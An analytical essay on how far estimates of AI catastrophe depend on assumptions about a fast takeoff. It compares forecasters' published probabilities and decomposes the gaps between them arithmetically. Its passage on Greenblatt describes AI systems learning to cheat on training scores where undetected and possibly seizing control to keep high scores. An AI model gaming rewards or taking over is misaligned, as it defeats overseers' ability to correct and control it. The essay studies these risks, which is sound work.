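# How much estimates of AI catastrophe depend on a fast takeoff

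## What takeoff means and what the probabilities measure

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree widely about how a takeoff would unfold and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Some people who expect AI to improve gradually give much lower probabilities of catastrophe than people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress accelerates. A person's probability of a catastrophe from AI is informally called P(doom).

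People who disagree about takeoff often also disagree about alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to build capable AI systems that do not seek power or goals their makers did not intend. Either disagreement could change their estimates of catastrophe, so the gap between those estimates may not be a direct effect of the takeoff assumption. "Fast takeoff" and "catastrophe" each cover several different things, and these meanings need to be separated before anyone can work out how much of the gap each disagreement explains.

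### Four claims under one name

In the plainest sense, a fast takeoff is a short one, but writers draw the line in different places. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers on long-term risk, say a fast takeoff might last days, weeks or months, and a slow one years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a stricter standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The research group AI Impacts records his terms as minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's. Risk depends on whether society has time to respond to each step, and by that standard anything from days to about a year is fast.

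"Fast takeoff" can also mean a discontinuity, which is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that modelled the arguments over AI risk as a network of linked hypotheses, gives several ways this might happen near human level. A system's other components might work only once the last one is added. For example, a computer emulation of a human brain that was 99 per cent finished would presumably have far less than 99 per cent of the abilities of a complete one. Or the first human-level system might arrive when spare computing hardware is so plentiful that its owners can immediately copy it or speed it up.

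An intelligence explosion is a claim about what causes progress, not how long it takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation common in this literature, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is AI capability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly present capability feeds further growth. If r is below 1, capability grows more slowly than an exponential; if r is exactly 1, it grows exponentially; and if r is above 1, it goes to infinity at a finite date. (Ord doubts that anyone in the field thinks real capability would become infinite. The model would stop fitting before then.) He also finds cases in between, such as dA/dt = A log A, where capability outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. For capability to reach infinity at a finite date, the time each AI system takes to help build its successor must shrink rapidly towards zero. So someone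 can be sure that AI will improve AI without knowing whether the result will be an explosion, a modest speed-up or a feedback loop that dies out.

Finally, "fast takeoff" may include the idea that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor or system to overpower all others. When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the dispute in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he combined this idea with discontinuity. He described fast takeoff as "a breakthrough within a small group" and contrasted it with continuous acceleration across a wider field.

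One of these claims can easily be true while others are false. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a takeoff can be fast while capability stays on trend, no group is far ahead, and something other than AI feedback drives the progress. Suppose that five companies each train a larger model every month for ten months. Human engineers do all the design work, each model is somewhat better than the last, as a steep trend of several years would predict, and no company is ever more than a few weeks ahead. If AI is far beyond human ability after those ten months, the takeoff has been fast without a discontinuity, an intelligence explosion or a decisive advantage. There could also be a discontinuity without a fast takeoff, if a laboratory found a missing component and jumped well above the trend to human level, but everybody then made slow progress for thirty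 years.

People's actual positions also mix the claims. The table shows how *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* interprets the public views of Eliezer Yudkowsky (a founder of the field of AI alignment), Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, and a generic sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity near human level, apart from self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
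| World economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
| Capability spread over many comparable systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Christiano is a leading gradualist, but he also expects an intelligence explosion. Hanson does not expect one, but he does expect an economy that doubles within months, which most people would call fast. Sorting forecasters into "explosion" and "gradual" camps therefore puts some in both and can misdescribe others.

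### How the claims came together

The feedback loop is the oldest part. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, cites Alan Turing as a forerunner. Turing thought in 1951 that once machines had begun to think, they would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959 and gave it that name in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones.

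Good's well-known passage gives no figure for how long the explosion would take and does not discuss rival projects. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*). He thought the explosion was unquestionable once such a machine existed but left open whether the machine would be docile, so takeoff and alignment were separate questions from the start.

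In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued at length about takeoff in the AI-Foom Debate ("foom" is slang for a very sudden one). Much of their disagreement was about whether takeoff would be local or distributed. Yudkowsky thought one project would improve itself past the rest of the world, while Hanson thought gains would spread through the whole economy. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section on this question.

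Bostrom added a timescale in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that predates his book *Superintelligence*. He suggested that AI might go from roughly human level to full superintelligence in days rather than years. The book then set out a scale of takeoff speeds and discussed how a leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Readers who first met the subject there could easily treat these claims as a single assumption. Carlsmith reports that some people he has met believe existential risk from misaligned AI requires some combination of them. He disagrees, and his own argument assumes none of them.

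### Christiano's output test

Christiano's essay instead defines takeoff speed by the growth of world output, which statisticians already measure. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Both rates are far outside experience. At 3 per cent growth a year, world output takes about 23 years to double; doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year.

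"Slow" is therefore a misleading label. In Christiano's view, AI changes the world sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems transform the economy before any superintelligent one exists (Yudkowsky disputes this way of putting it). In a 2024 LessWrong post, Raemon called "slow" a "terrible term" for what may be an even faster takeoff. "Gradual" is more accurate because each system is only somewhat better than the last, however quickly they follow one another.

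*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of how abrupt a takeoff can be and still count as slow under the test. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is one unit, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output, because the total then goes from two units to four. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced about 1 per cent as much (1/81, after four years of tripling are undone). Over those four years the total rises from about 1.01 units to 2, just short of doubling, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, although AI goes from about 1 per cent of the world economy to half of it in four years.

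The test is also limited because economic output may not track capability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, note that Bostrom's clock-time definition and Christiano's economic one diverge if capabilities grow rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* similarly distinguishes capabilities from impacts. An AI might go from human level to far beyond it over two years in small, visible steps. Unless earlier systems had already raised output a great deal, no four-year doubling would come first, and Christiano's test would class the takeoff as fast even though there was no jump.

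Yudkowsky's expectation is more extreme. In an exchange about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he wrote that in his main scenario the economy grows about 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly dies. Economic statistics would give no warning in that scenario.

### Probabilities of what?

"Doom", like "takeoff", has several meanings. Some published probabilities are for human extinction. Others are for an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values come to control the world, whether or not people die. Still others are for an existential catastrophe, which is either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Carlsmith, following Ord's earlier book on existential risk, loosely describes an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach.

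AI could take over without causing human extinction, leaving billions of people alive with about as much say over the future as chimpanzees have now, in Carlsmith's comparison. Chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world, so a takeover does not require one dominant machine. Carlsmith thinks that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, but he makes this a separate premise because someone who expects the AI systems to create a good future could deny it. An existential catastrophe could also happen without an AI takeover if people ruined humanity's prospects with AI that they fully controlled.

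A forecaster's P(doom) can change with the definition of doom, even if her opinions stay the same. Suppose she thinks a takeover has a probability of 30 per cent and that half of all takeovers would kill everyone. Her P(doom) is 30 per cent if doom means any takeover, and 15 per cent if it means a takeover that kills everyone.

Deadlines have the same effect. Carlsmith's estimate concerns catastrophe by 2070, so it includes the chance that nobody builds sufficiently powerful AI by then. A probability conditional on such AI existing leaves that chance out. If powerful AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before the deadline and a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe once it arrives, the probability of catastrophe by the deadline is roughly 10 per cent, while the conditional probability is 20 per cent. A forecaster who expects powerful AI to arrive late may therefore give a low estimate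 for a given deadline even if she isn't optimistic about alignment.

The estimates also differ in which routes to catastrophe they include. Carlsmith's covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power in ways their makers did not intend, and only cases where all six premises of his argument hold. He calls it a lower bound even for catastrophes of that type, because one could happen even if a premise were false.

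Estimates also differ, less visibly, in the assumptions behind them about what people will do to reduce the danger. Some account for all the safety research, regulation and caution that the forecaster expects. Others describe a world without extra safety effort, and serve more as a warning than as a forecast. A person who believes that such effort will halve the risk can consistently give 40 per cent without it and 20 per cent with it. Comparing her 40 per cent with someone else's all-things-considered estimate would make the two appear to disagree when they may not.

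### Splitting a probability by takeoff

Once two people have the same outcome, deadline and assumptions about effort in mind, an elementary identity shows where their numbers can differ:

**P(catastrophe) = P(fast) × P(catastrophe if fast) + P(gradual) × P(catastrophe if gradual)**

To get the overall probability of catastrophe, a forecaster multiplies the probability of catastrophe in each kind of takeoff by the probability of that kind, then adds the results. The terms with "if" in them are conditional estimates. Fast and gradual takeoffs must be mutually exclusive and together cover every case, so P(gradual) is 1 minus P(fast). Forecasters therefore have to decide how to classify takeoffs that are short in calendar time but proceed by small steps, and different forecasters will classify them differently. If the estimate has a deadline, there is also a third possibility, that no takeoff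 happens before that date. A forecaster can give it a term of its own or make every probability conditional on a takeoff.

That leaves three independent inputs: how likely a fast takeoff is, how dangerous a fast takeoff would be, and how dangerous a gradual one would be. People can disagree about any of these, but only the first concerns which takeoff to expect. Views on how hard alignment is affect the two conditional estimates, and may well raise or lower both together.

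By the same identity, if a person's conditional estimates stay fixed and only her P(fast) changes, her P(doom) moves by that change multiplied by the difference between the two conditional estimates. The takeoff assumption therefore matters only if she thinks one kind of takeoff is safer than the other. If she thinks both are equally dangerous, she can change her mind completely about speed and keep the same P(doom). People who see a difference usually think gradual takeoff is safer, because it leaves more time for safety work.

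How much of a disagreement about catastrophe is due to takeoff can depend on the order in which the estimates are changed. Suppose Ann gives a fast takeoff 80 per cent, with a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is fast and 20 per cent if it is gradual. Her total is 48 + 4 = 52 per cent. Bob gives a fast takeoff 20 per cent, and his conditional estimates are half of hers, 30 and 10 per cent. His total is 6 + 8 = 14 per cent, 38 points lower. If Ann adopts only Bob's view of takeoff, her total falls to 28 per cent, so takeoff seems to explain 24 of the 38 points. But if she adopts his conditional estimates first, her total falls to 26 per cent, and adopting his view of takeoff then lowers it by only 12 points.

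Both calculations are correct. Takeoff matters more to Ann than to Bob, because her two conditional estimates differ by 40 points and his by only 20. The share of a gap that takeoff explains depends on whose conditional estimates one uses, unless both people see the same difference in danger between a fast takeoff and a gradual one.

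## Published estimates from gradualists and from people who expect an explosion

If the takeoff assumption explains most of the gap between estimates, people who expect an intelligence explosion should give clearly higher probabilities than gradualists for the same outcome over the same period. Testing this requires people who have stated both a takeoff view and a probability, and there are fewer of them than the many published estimates suggest.

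News reports usually give estimates of AI catastrophe without the assumptions behind them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 per cent for extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. None of these figures included a statement about takeoff. Second-hand lists also credit the researcher Carl Shulman with about 20 per cent and the forecaster Eli Lifland with a third or slightly more, but they often don't specify an outcome or a deadline.

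### Which takeoff each person expects

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect the most abrupt takeoff, though readers disagree about exactly what they assume. Clara Collier wrote in *More Was Possible*, her review of their 2025 book for Asterisk, that most researchers who worry about AI takeover are much less convinced than MIRI that one AI will rapidly become able to defeat all of humanity. In a comment under a rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she withdrew her strongest description of the book's premise but maintained that its scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

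Collier also separates MIRI from the proponents of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others. These proponents are known for expecting an explosion, but according to Asterisk, they expect several competing AIs to become more capable and more power-seeking over a period of years, with plenty of chances for people to catch them. That account puts them closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky on discontinuity and on a single decisive lead.

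Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Dwarkesh Patel in the summer of 2026, in the podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, that he expects AI to take over all of AI research and development around 2030 or 2031. His median expectation is that four or five years' worth of AI progress would then happen in a single year. He said five years' worth is roughly the progress from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The philosopher Will MacAskill argued in 2025 that people should prepare for an intelligence explosion, probably three to seven years away, that would bring a century of change in about ten years. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, agrees with Yudkowsky on nearly everything important and expects the same kind of sudden takeoff.

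In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He then estimates how long it will take to get from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields, giving a 25 per cent chance of less than one year, 50 per cent of less than four and 75 per cent of less than ten. If a fast takeoff is one that takes less than about a year, he gives it at most a 25 per cent chance. The chance would be lower on a stricter standard, because he thinks it is only 25 per cent likely that, within two years of AGI, AI will be able to advance technology by a century in one year.

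Rohin Shah, a gradualist who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has given separate numbers for two kinds of takeoff. He told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that he expects people to see problems coming. He thinks researchers can already work by trial and error on the underlying challenges, such as overseeing systems that outperform their overseers. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is harder to classify. He co-wrote the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment", whose argument does not require an explosion.

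Christiano no longer fits under one label. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that full automation of AI research might lead to "a rapid intelligence explosion". He thinks the six months after that point could bring more algorithmic progress than the near-decade since researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That is a fast takeoff by the calendar, so anyone who cites him today as expecting a slow takeoff is citing an old position. His newer view doesn't contradict the earlier one outright, since he was already a gradualist who expected an explosion.

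| Person | Takeoff view | Outcome | Deadline | Number | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Explosion, with a jump | Human extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | None | None; "the expected outcome" | MIRI's *The Problem*, 2025 |
| Shapira | Sudden explosion | Loss of over 99% of future value | 2050 | 50% | Shapira, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, 2026 |
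| Greenblatt | Four or five years' progress in one | AI takeover | 2040 | 35–40% | Dwarkesh, 2026 |
| MacAskill | Takes an explosion seriously | AI takeover | None | 1–40% | *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 |
| Christiano | Rapid explosion possible | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% | Christiano, September 2026 |
| Christiano (older) | Gradual | AI takeover | None | 22% | His post of April 2023 |
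| Christiano (older) | Gradual | Future irreversibly messed up | Ten years after powerful AI | 46% | His post of April 2023 |
| Alexander | Median four years from AGI to superhuman AI | The first AIs that humans could no longer stop want to eliminate humanity | None | 20% | Astral Codex Ten, 2026 |
| Duvenaud | Risk needs no explosion | Destruction of much of what humanity values | 2100 | 70–80% | Wiblin, August 2025 |
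| Hubinger | Not stated | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% | Axios, 2026 |
| Hinton | Not stated | Human extinction | None | 10–20% | Axios, 2026 |
| Amodei | Not stated | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | Axios, for a statement of 2025 |

Only a few rows concern the same outcome. Christiano, a gradualist, puts the probability of AI takeover at 22 per cent, compared with Greenblatt's 35 to 40 per cent. Greenblatt's estimate is higher, as expected, but by less than a factor of two. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt's estimate came three years later and covers only the period to 2040. MacAskill's range includes both estimates. Duvenaud gives the highest number in the table, and his argument does not depend on an explosion. Nobody in the table both rejects an intelligence explosion and gives a dated probability of AI takeover, which is the estimate this comparison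 most needs.

### One gradualist, five answers

Christiano's list from April 2023 is old, but it shows how much estimates can vary while the view of takeoff stays the same. He had found that people who asked him for the chance of a really bad outcome were asking several different questions, so he answered each one. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
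|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other failures during rapid change |

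The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some futures twice. The 11 per cent for takeovers that kill most people is part of both the first row and the second. It is half of the 22 per cent for takeover because Christiano thought that AI systems could well seize control and leave most people alive. The last 15 points are for futures without mass deaths or takeover, in which people drive themselves crazy, create a permanent dystopia or make unwise commitments they can't undo.

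Christiano could therefore have given 11, 15, 20, 22 or 46 per cent as his P(doom) that day. The largest figure is about four times the smallest, though all five reflect the same view of takeoff. One reader of the post, who put the chance of a ruined future at 80 to 90 per cent, replied that he had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20 than to 50, and that their views were closer than he had believed.

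The ratio between the probabilities of different outcomes also varies among forecasters, so halving everyone's estimate of "doom" to get "extinction" would be about right for some and badly wrong for others. On Christiano's figures, most people die within the ten years in at most 43 per cent of the ruined futures (20 out of 46). Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has put doom at about 12 per cent and extinction by 2050 at 9 per cent or more, so extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of his estimate of doom.

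Estimates depend as much on how hard people are assumed to try to prevent a disaster as on which outcome is being estimated. In his list, Christiano assumed that people would try, and put the chance that human-built systems take over at 15 per cent. In the discussion below the list, he raised this to about 50 per cent for a world that made no effort at all to avoid takeover. If nobody ever made any effort, he expected eventual takeover to be 80 to 90 per cent likely, though he doubted that anyone could describe such a world coherently. A gradualist's estimate can therefore be close to Yudkowsky's if it assumes that nobody tries to prevent takeover.

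He warned against reading the figures closely. He wrote that they should be treated as having half a significant figure, and that he might answer the same question with 33, 50 or 66 per cent on different days. That 33-point range is wider than the gap between his takeover estimate and Greenblatt's.

In 2026, Christiano put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. Together these figures imply that if the first year passes safely, each of the following two carries a risk of nearly 6 per cent, so he expects the danger to grow. The 15 per cent is probably a rise from his old 22 per cent, because it covers only three years and much of the danger may come later. By his own account, it could take several years just to automate AI research. In 2023 he had given the same 15 per cent to takeover by human-built systems with no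 deadline.

He attributes his change of mind to the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. He also says that an explosion would make alignment technically harder and raise the stakes of failure. He therefore became more pessimistic about takeoff and alignment together, and we can't tell from the published numbers how much of the increase came from each.

### People who break the pattern

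MacAskill is the clearest example of someone who expects an explosion without expecting doom. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes his view that takeover risk is "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)". He gives the range only as an example, and it is too wide to serve as a forecast. It does imply that he considers an AI takeover less likely than not, even with an explosion.

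The reason seems to be that MacAskill thinks people can reduce the risk. He favours trying many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow the explosion itself, so he treats the speed of takeoff as partly a choice. He expects that people may notice the danger and reduce both the probability of a fast takeoff and the danger if one happens. Someone who thinks people can't change the speed of takeoff would multiply that probability by that danger without allowing for this response. His range also covers only takeover. He lists human coups and the concentration of power as further problems on an existential scale, so his probability of existential catastrophe from all causes should be higher than his probability of takeover.

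Greenblatt's number is at the top of MacAskill's range, and he too thinks a lot depends on human conduct. The danger he described to Dwarkesh begins with training that rewards AI systems for high scores. Developers catch and penalise some cheating but reward the cheating they miss, so the systems learn to pursue the score by whatever means go undetected. Once such systems run most research and are too complex for people to supervise, seizing control may become the most reliable way to get a high score. Yet Greenblatt finds it plausible that quite mundane work would prevent this: fixing each problem properly, testing whether the fix holds, and letting outsiders check. He fears that companies and governments in a race won't pay for it. A machine-written abstract of Greenblatt (2025), *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives his estimate of takeover risk as 7 per cent with the most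 serious effort and 75 per cent with almost none.

Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten has the same feature on a smaller scale. He thinks it 50 per cent likely that the first AIs beyond the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives push them. With the effort companies are making now, he puts the chance at 20 per cent. He then adds a 30 per cent chance that, if those AIs do not eliminate humanity, something else permanently curtails its potential, such as partly misaligned AI, an abhorrent regime or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. If the 30 per cent applies to the remaining 80, as his wording suggests, and hostile AIs always succeed, the total is 20 + 24 = 44 per cent. This is close to the 46 per cent that Christiano, whose takeoff views also fall between the extremes, gives for a similarly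 broad outcome.

Duvenaud is an exception among gradualists because his estimate is high. He told Wiblin that doom by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, is 70 to 80 per cent likely. (Four months earlier, the title of the Doom Debates episode *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* (2025) put his estimate at 85 per cent.) His argument assumes that researchers solve alignment in the ordinary sense, so that each AI faithfully does what its operator wants. Once AI can do people's work, states and companies no longer depend on their labour. According to 80,000 Hours, he describes citizens living on a government income who become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government to give their group more money is the only way left to get ahead. Meanwhile, the same resources could support millions of digital beings that seem more sympathetic, and keeping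 "legacy" humans comes to look irresponsible. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, he also discussed how property rights could erode and how culture could shift in the AIs' favour. All this could happen gradually, without any AI seizing power.

Neither explanation of the gap accounts for Duvenaud's estimate. His argument does not depend on an explosion, and it would hold even if alignment were easy. He disagrees with the optimistic gradualists about whether society can correct a slow change. They assume that more time helps, but he thinks competition would keep displacing people during that time. His estimate also covers about seventy-five years, while Greenblatt's estimate of AI takeover covers fourteen. If Duvenaud had given a figure for 2040, it might have been far lower.

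Shapira's estimates for doom and for a sudden takeoff cover different periods, so he is not another very pessimistic gradualist, though the published description of his 2026 interview makes him look like one. It pairs a "50% P(Doom)" with a "10% P(Foom)". If both covered the same period, at least 40 of the 50 points would have to come from futures without a sudden takeoff. In the interview, however, the 10 per cent is the chance of a sudden takeoff within the next year, "maybe two years", while the 50 per cent runs to 2050. He also gives 40 per cent for an unstoppable, catastrophic loss of control by the early 2030s. A sentence before he gives the 10 per cent for takeoff, he gives the same figure for doom in the next year, because he thinks a takeoff of this kind would almost certainly be fatal, which is the standard view of the explosion camp.

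### What comparing people can and cannot show

Comparing people can show whether two opinions go together, but not whether one causes the other. Even if a much larger table did show high estimates of catastrophe among people who expect an explosion, the reason might be their views on alignment. Testing this would require changing a person's view of takeoff, holding their other views fixed, and seeing whether their estimate changed.

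A simpler reason to expect the two opinions to correlate is that people learn them together. Shapira says he came across Yudkowsky's writing at 20 and has held to its arguments his whole adult life. In a discussion below Christiano's statement, a commenter who has worked on the subject in the San Francisco Bay Area since 2016 recalls Yudkowsky and Christiano as the two main thought leaders, with Yudkowsky representing the view that alignment is very difficult and Christiano the view that it is relatively easy. They also represented sudden and gradual takeoff, respectively. If newcomers adopted the whole outlook of one or the other, a hundred forecasters' answers to the two questions could be strongly correlated and still reflect little more than two independent opinions.

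People also use these figures to express more than a forecast. Shapira regards a P(doom) of 0.01 per cent as a serious error and says he uses the number 50 to express his disagreement, though he would not quarrel with 12. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A change of method alone can move an estimate a long way. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%* (2026), Liam Robins writes that most of the increase in his estimate came from dropping an adjustment that had cut the figure he reached by his own reasoning by more than a factor of ten, and only a modest part came from new evidence. Second-hand reports of the same person's estimate can also differ. Axios gave Amodei's figure as 25 per cent in one article and as 10 to 25 per cent in another, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), on the same day.

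Some well-known people, including a few who supply these figures, think nobody should take them seriously. Hinton told CNN, as quoted by Axios, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The AI researcher Yann LeCun also calls any number a wild guess and says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor decline to give a number. They argue that there are no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so a probability of AI catastrophe is only an opinion expressed as a number, and governments should not base policy on it.

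Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to give a probability also affects the comparison between the two camps. They regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread through society slowly, which places them among the less worried gradualists. If gradualists like them tend not to publish estimates, the published gradualist numbers will be higher than those gradualists as a whole would give. Similarly, at the other extreme, MIRI calls extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with present methods but gives no percentage. Without numbers from either end, a table of published estimates probably makes the two camps look closer together than they are.

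## Estimates one person gives for both kinds of takeoff

When one forecaster gives an estimate for each kind of takeoff, most of her other opinions stay the same, so the difference between her two estimates is better evidence of the effect of takeoff than a comparison between people. Very few people have published such a pair. The clearest example comes from Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019.

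### Shah's two numbers

The interviewers asked Shah how likely things were to go well without extra safety work by people like them. He said 80 to 90 per cent and settled on about 90, though he said this felt far too confident. That leaves about 10 per cent for catastrophe. His biggest reason for optimism was that takeoff would probably be gradual, so people could find and fix faults in AI systems along the way. He called this a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change his estimate.

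He also considered the opposite case, in which the best AI in the world goes from below human level to vastly smarter than any human in a week. For that case he gave "70% of doom or something, maybe more".

Shah's 10 per cent estimate covers only catastrophes in which AI systems pursue goals that are not ours, so it leaves out misuse and war. It assumes no further effort from longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future and who did much of the early work on AI risk. It is also not adjusted for what other researchers think. He later wrote that at another time of day he might have put the chance of safety at 80 or 95 per cent, though probably not at 70 or 99. He trusted his 70 per cent estimate for doom even less, because he had no clear picture of a world in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in a week.

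A one-week takeoff is also at the extreme end of fast takeoff. Nobody asked Shah about a takeoff of ten months, and his estimate for that might have been lower. He did say he would be "pretty worried" if AI stayed at twice human level for a few months and someone then suddenly deployed a system thousands of times better.

Even two estimates from the same person don't fully isolate the effect of takeoff speed. Shah said that if takeoff were fast, lots of things about the world would be weird and he wouldn't really understand the world. For instance, he disagreed with MIRI about whether intelligence has a simple core that somebody could discover and program. A week-long takeoff would be evidence that MIRI was right about that, and perhaps about alignment too. Some of the rise from 10 to 70 per cent may therefore come from other beliefs he would revise if he learned that takeoff was fast.

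### Changing only the chance of a fast takeoff

In the interview, Shah said that gradual takeoff was much more likely than fast takeoff but gave no probability for either. His other figures, a 70 per cent chance of doom given a fast takeoff and a 10 per cent chance overall, imply that fast takeoff is at most about 14 per cent likely. If it were any more likely, the risk from fast takeoff alone would exceed his overall figure.

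If he gave fast takeoff a probability of 5 per cent, it contributes 3.5 points of his 10 per cent total, and gradual takeoff contributes the other 6.5. His risk if takeoff is gradual must then be about 7 per cent (6.5 divided by 0.95). If the probability of a fast takeoff were 90 per cent instead, and his risk for each kind of takeoff stayed the same, his total would be 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 7, or about 64 per cent.

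Changing only the takeoff assumption therefore multiplies his estimate by more than six, but he would still give humanity a better than one in three chance of surviving. Anyone who considers extinction nearly certain must also disagree with him about how dangerous at least one kind of takeoff is. The size of that disagreement depends on how far above 70 per cent one takes Shah's "maybe more" to reach. If his risk for a fast takeoff were 95 per cent, the same change would bring his total to about 86 per cent.

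In a later online discussion, Shah wrote that he was pretty pessimistic about worlds with a discontinuous takeoff, and that this should maybe add 5 percentage points to his 10 per cent estimate. The original figure may therefore have mostly left out fast takeoff. If so, his risk for a gradual takeoff is 10 per cent and his total is 15 per cent. The risk differs by 60 points between the two kinds of takeoff, so the extra 5 points imply a probability of about 8 per cent for a fast one, close to the assumed 5 per cent. Raising the probability of a fast takeoff to 90 per cent again gives a total risk of 64 per cent.

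He also guessed that longtermists' efforts might halve the original 10 per cent, and that discontinuous takeoff would then add about 4 points. If the chance of a fast takeoff is still 8 per cent, the risk of catastrophe given one would be about 53 per cent. Safety work would thus halve the danger of a gradual takeoff but reduce the danger of a fast one by only a quarter. Shah called the halved figure "very made up", so these results only suggest the direction of his intuitions.

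### Dividing the gap between two people

Takeoff explained either 24 or 12 points of the gap between Ann and Bob, the two invented forecasters, depending on whose conditional estimates one used. A formula that treats both people alike can avoid this choice. In it, f is the probability of a fast takeoff, F is the risk if takeoff is fast, and S is the risk if it is gradual. A bar marks the average of the two people's values, and each difference is the first person's value minus the second's.

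**gap = (difference in f) × (average of F − S) + f̄ × (difference in F) + (1 − f̄) × (difference in S)**

The first term is the part of the gap that comes from expecting different takeoffs. The other two come from disagreeing about how dangerous each kind of takeoff would be. The three terms always add up to the whole gap. For Ann and Bob, the first term is 0.6 × 30, or 18 points, which is halfway between 24 and 12.

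To apply the formula, we compare Shah with an invented pessimist who thinks a fast takeoff is 90 per cent likely and, if it happens, 97 per cent likely to be catastrophic. Her S could be almost anything, so the table shows results for two values. We still assume that Shah gives a fast takeoff a 5 per cent chance.

| | Pessimist's S is 80% | Pessimist's S is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist's total | 95% | 90% |
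| Gap between her total and Shah's | 85 points | 80 points |
| From the likelihood of a fast takeoff | 34 points (40% of the gap) | 55 points (69% of the gap) |
| From the danger of a fast takeoff | 13 points | 13 points |
| From the danger of a gradual takeoff | 38 points | 12 points |

The two pessimists would sound almost the same in public because their totals are only 5 points apart, but they would react very differently to evidence about takeoff. If both came to agree with Shah that a fast takeoff was only 5 per cent likely, the total for the one with the lower S would fall from 90 to about 33 per cent. The other's total would fall from 95 to 81 per cent, which would still be among the highest in the field.

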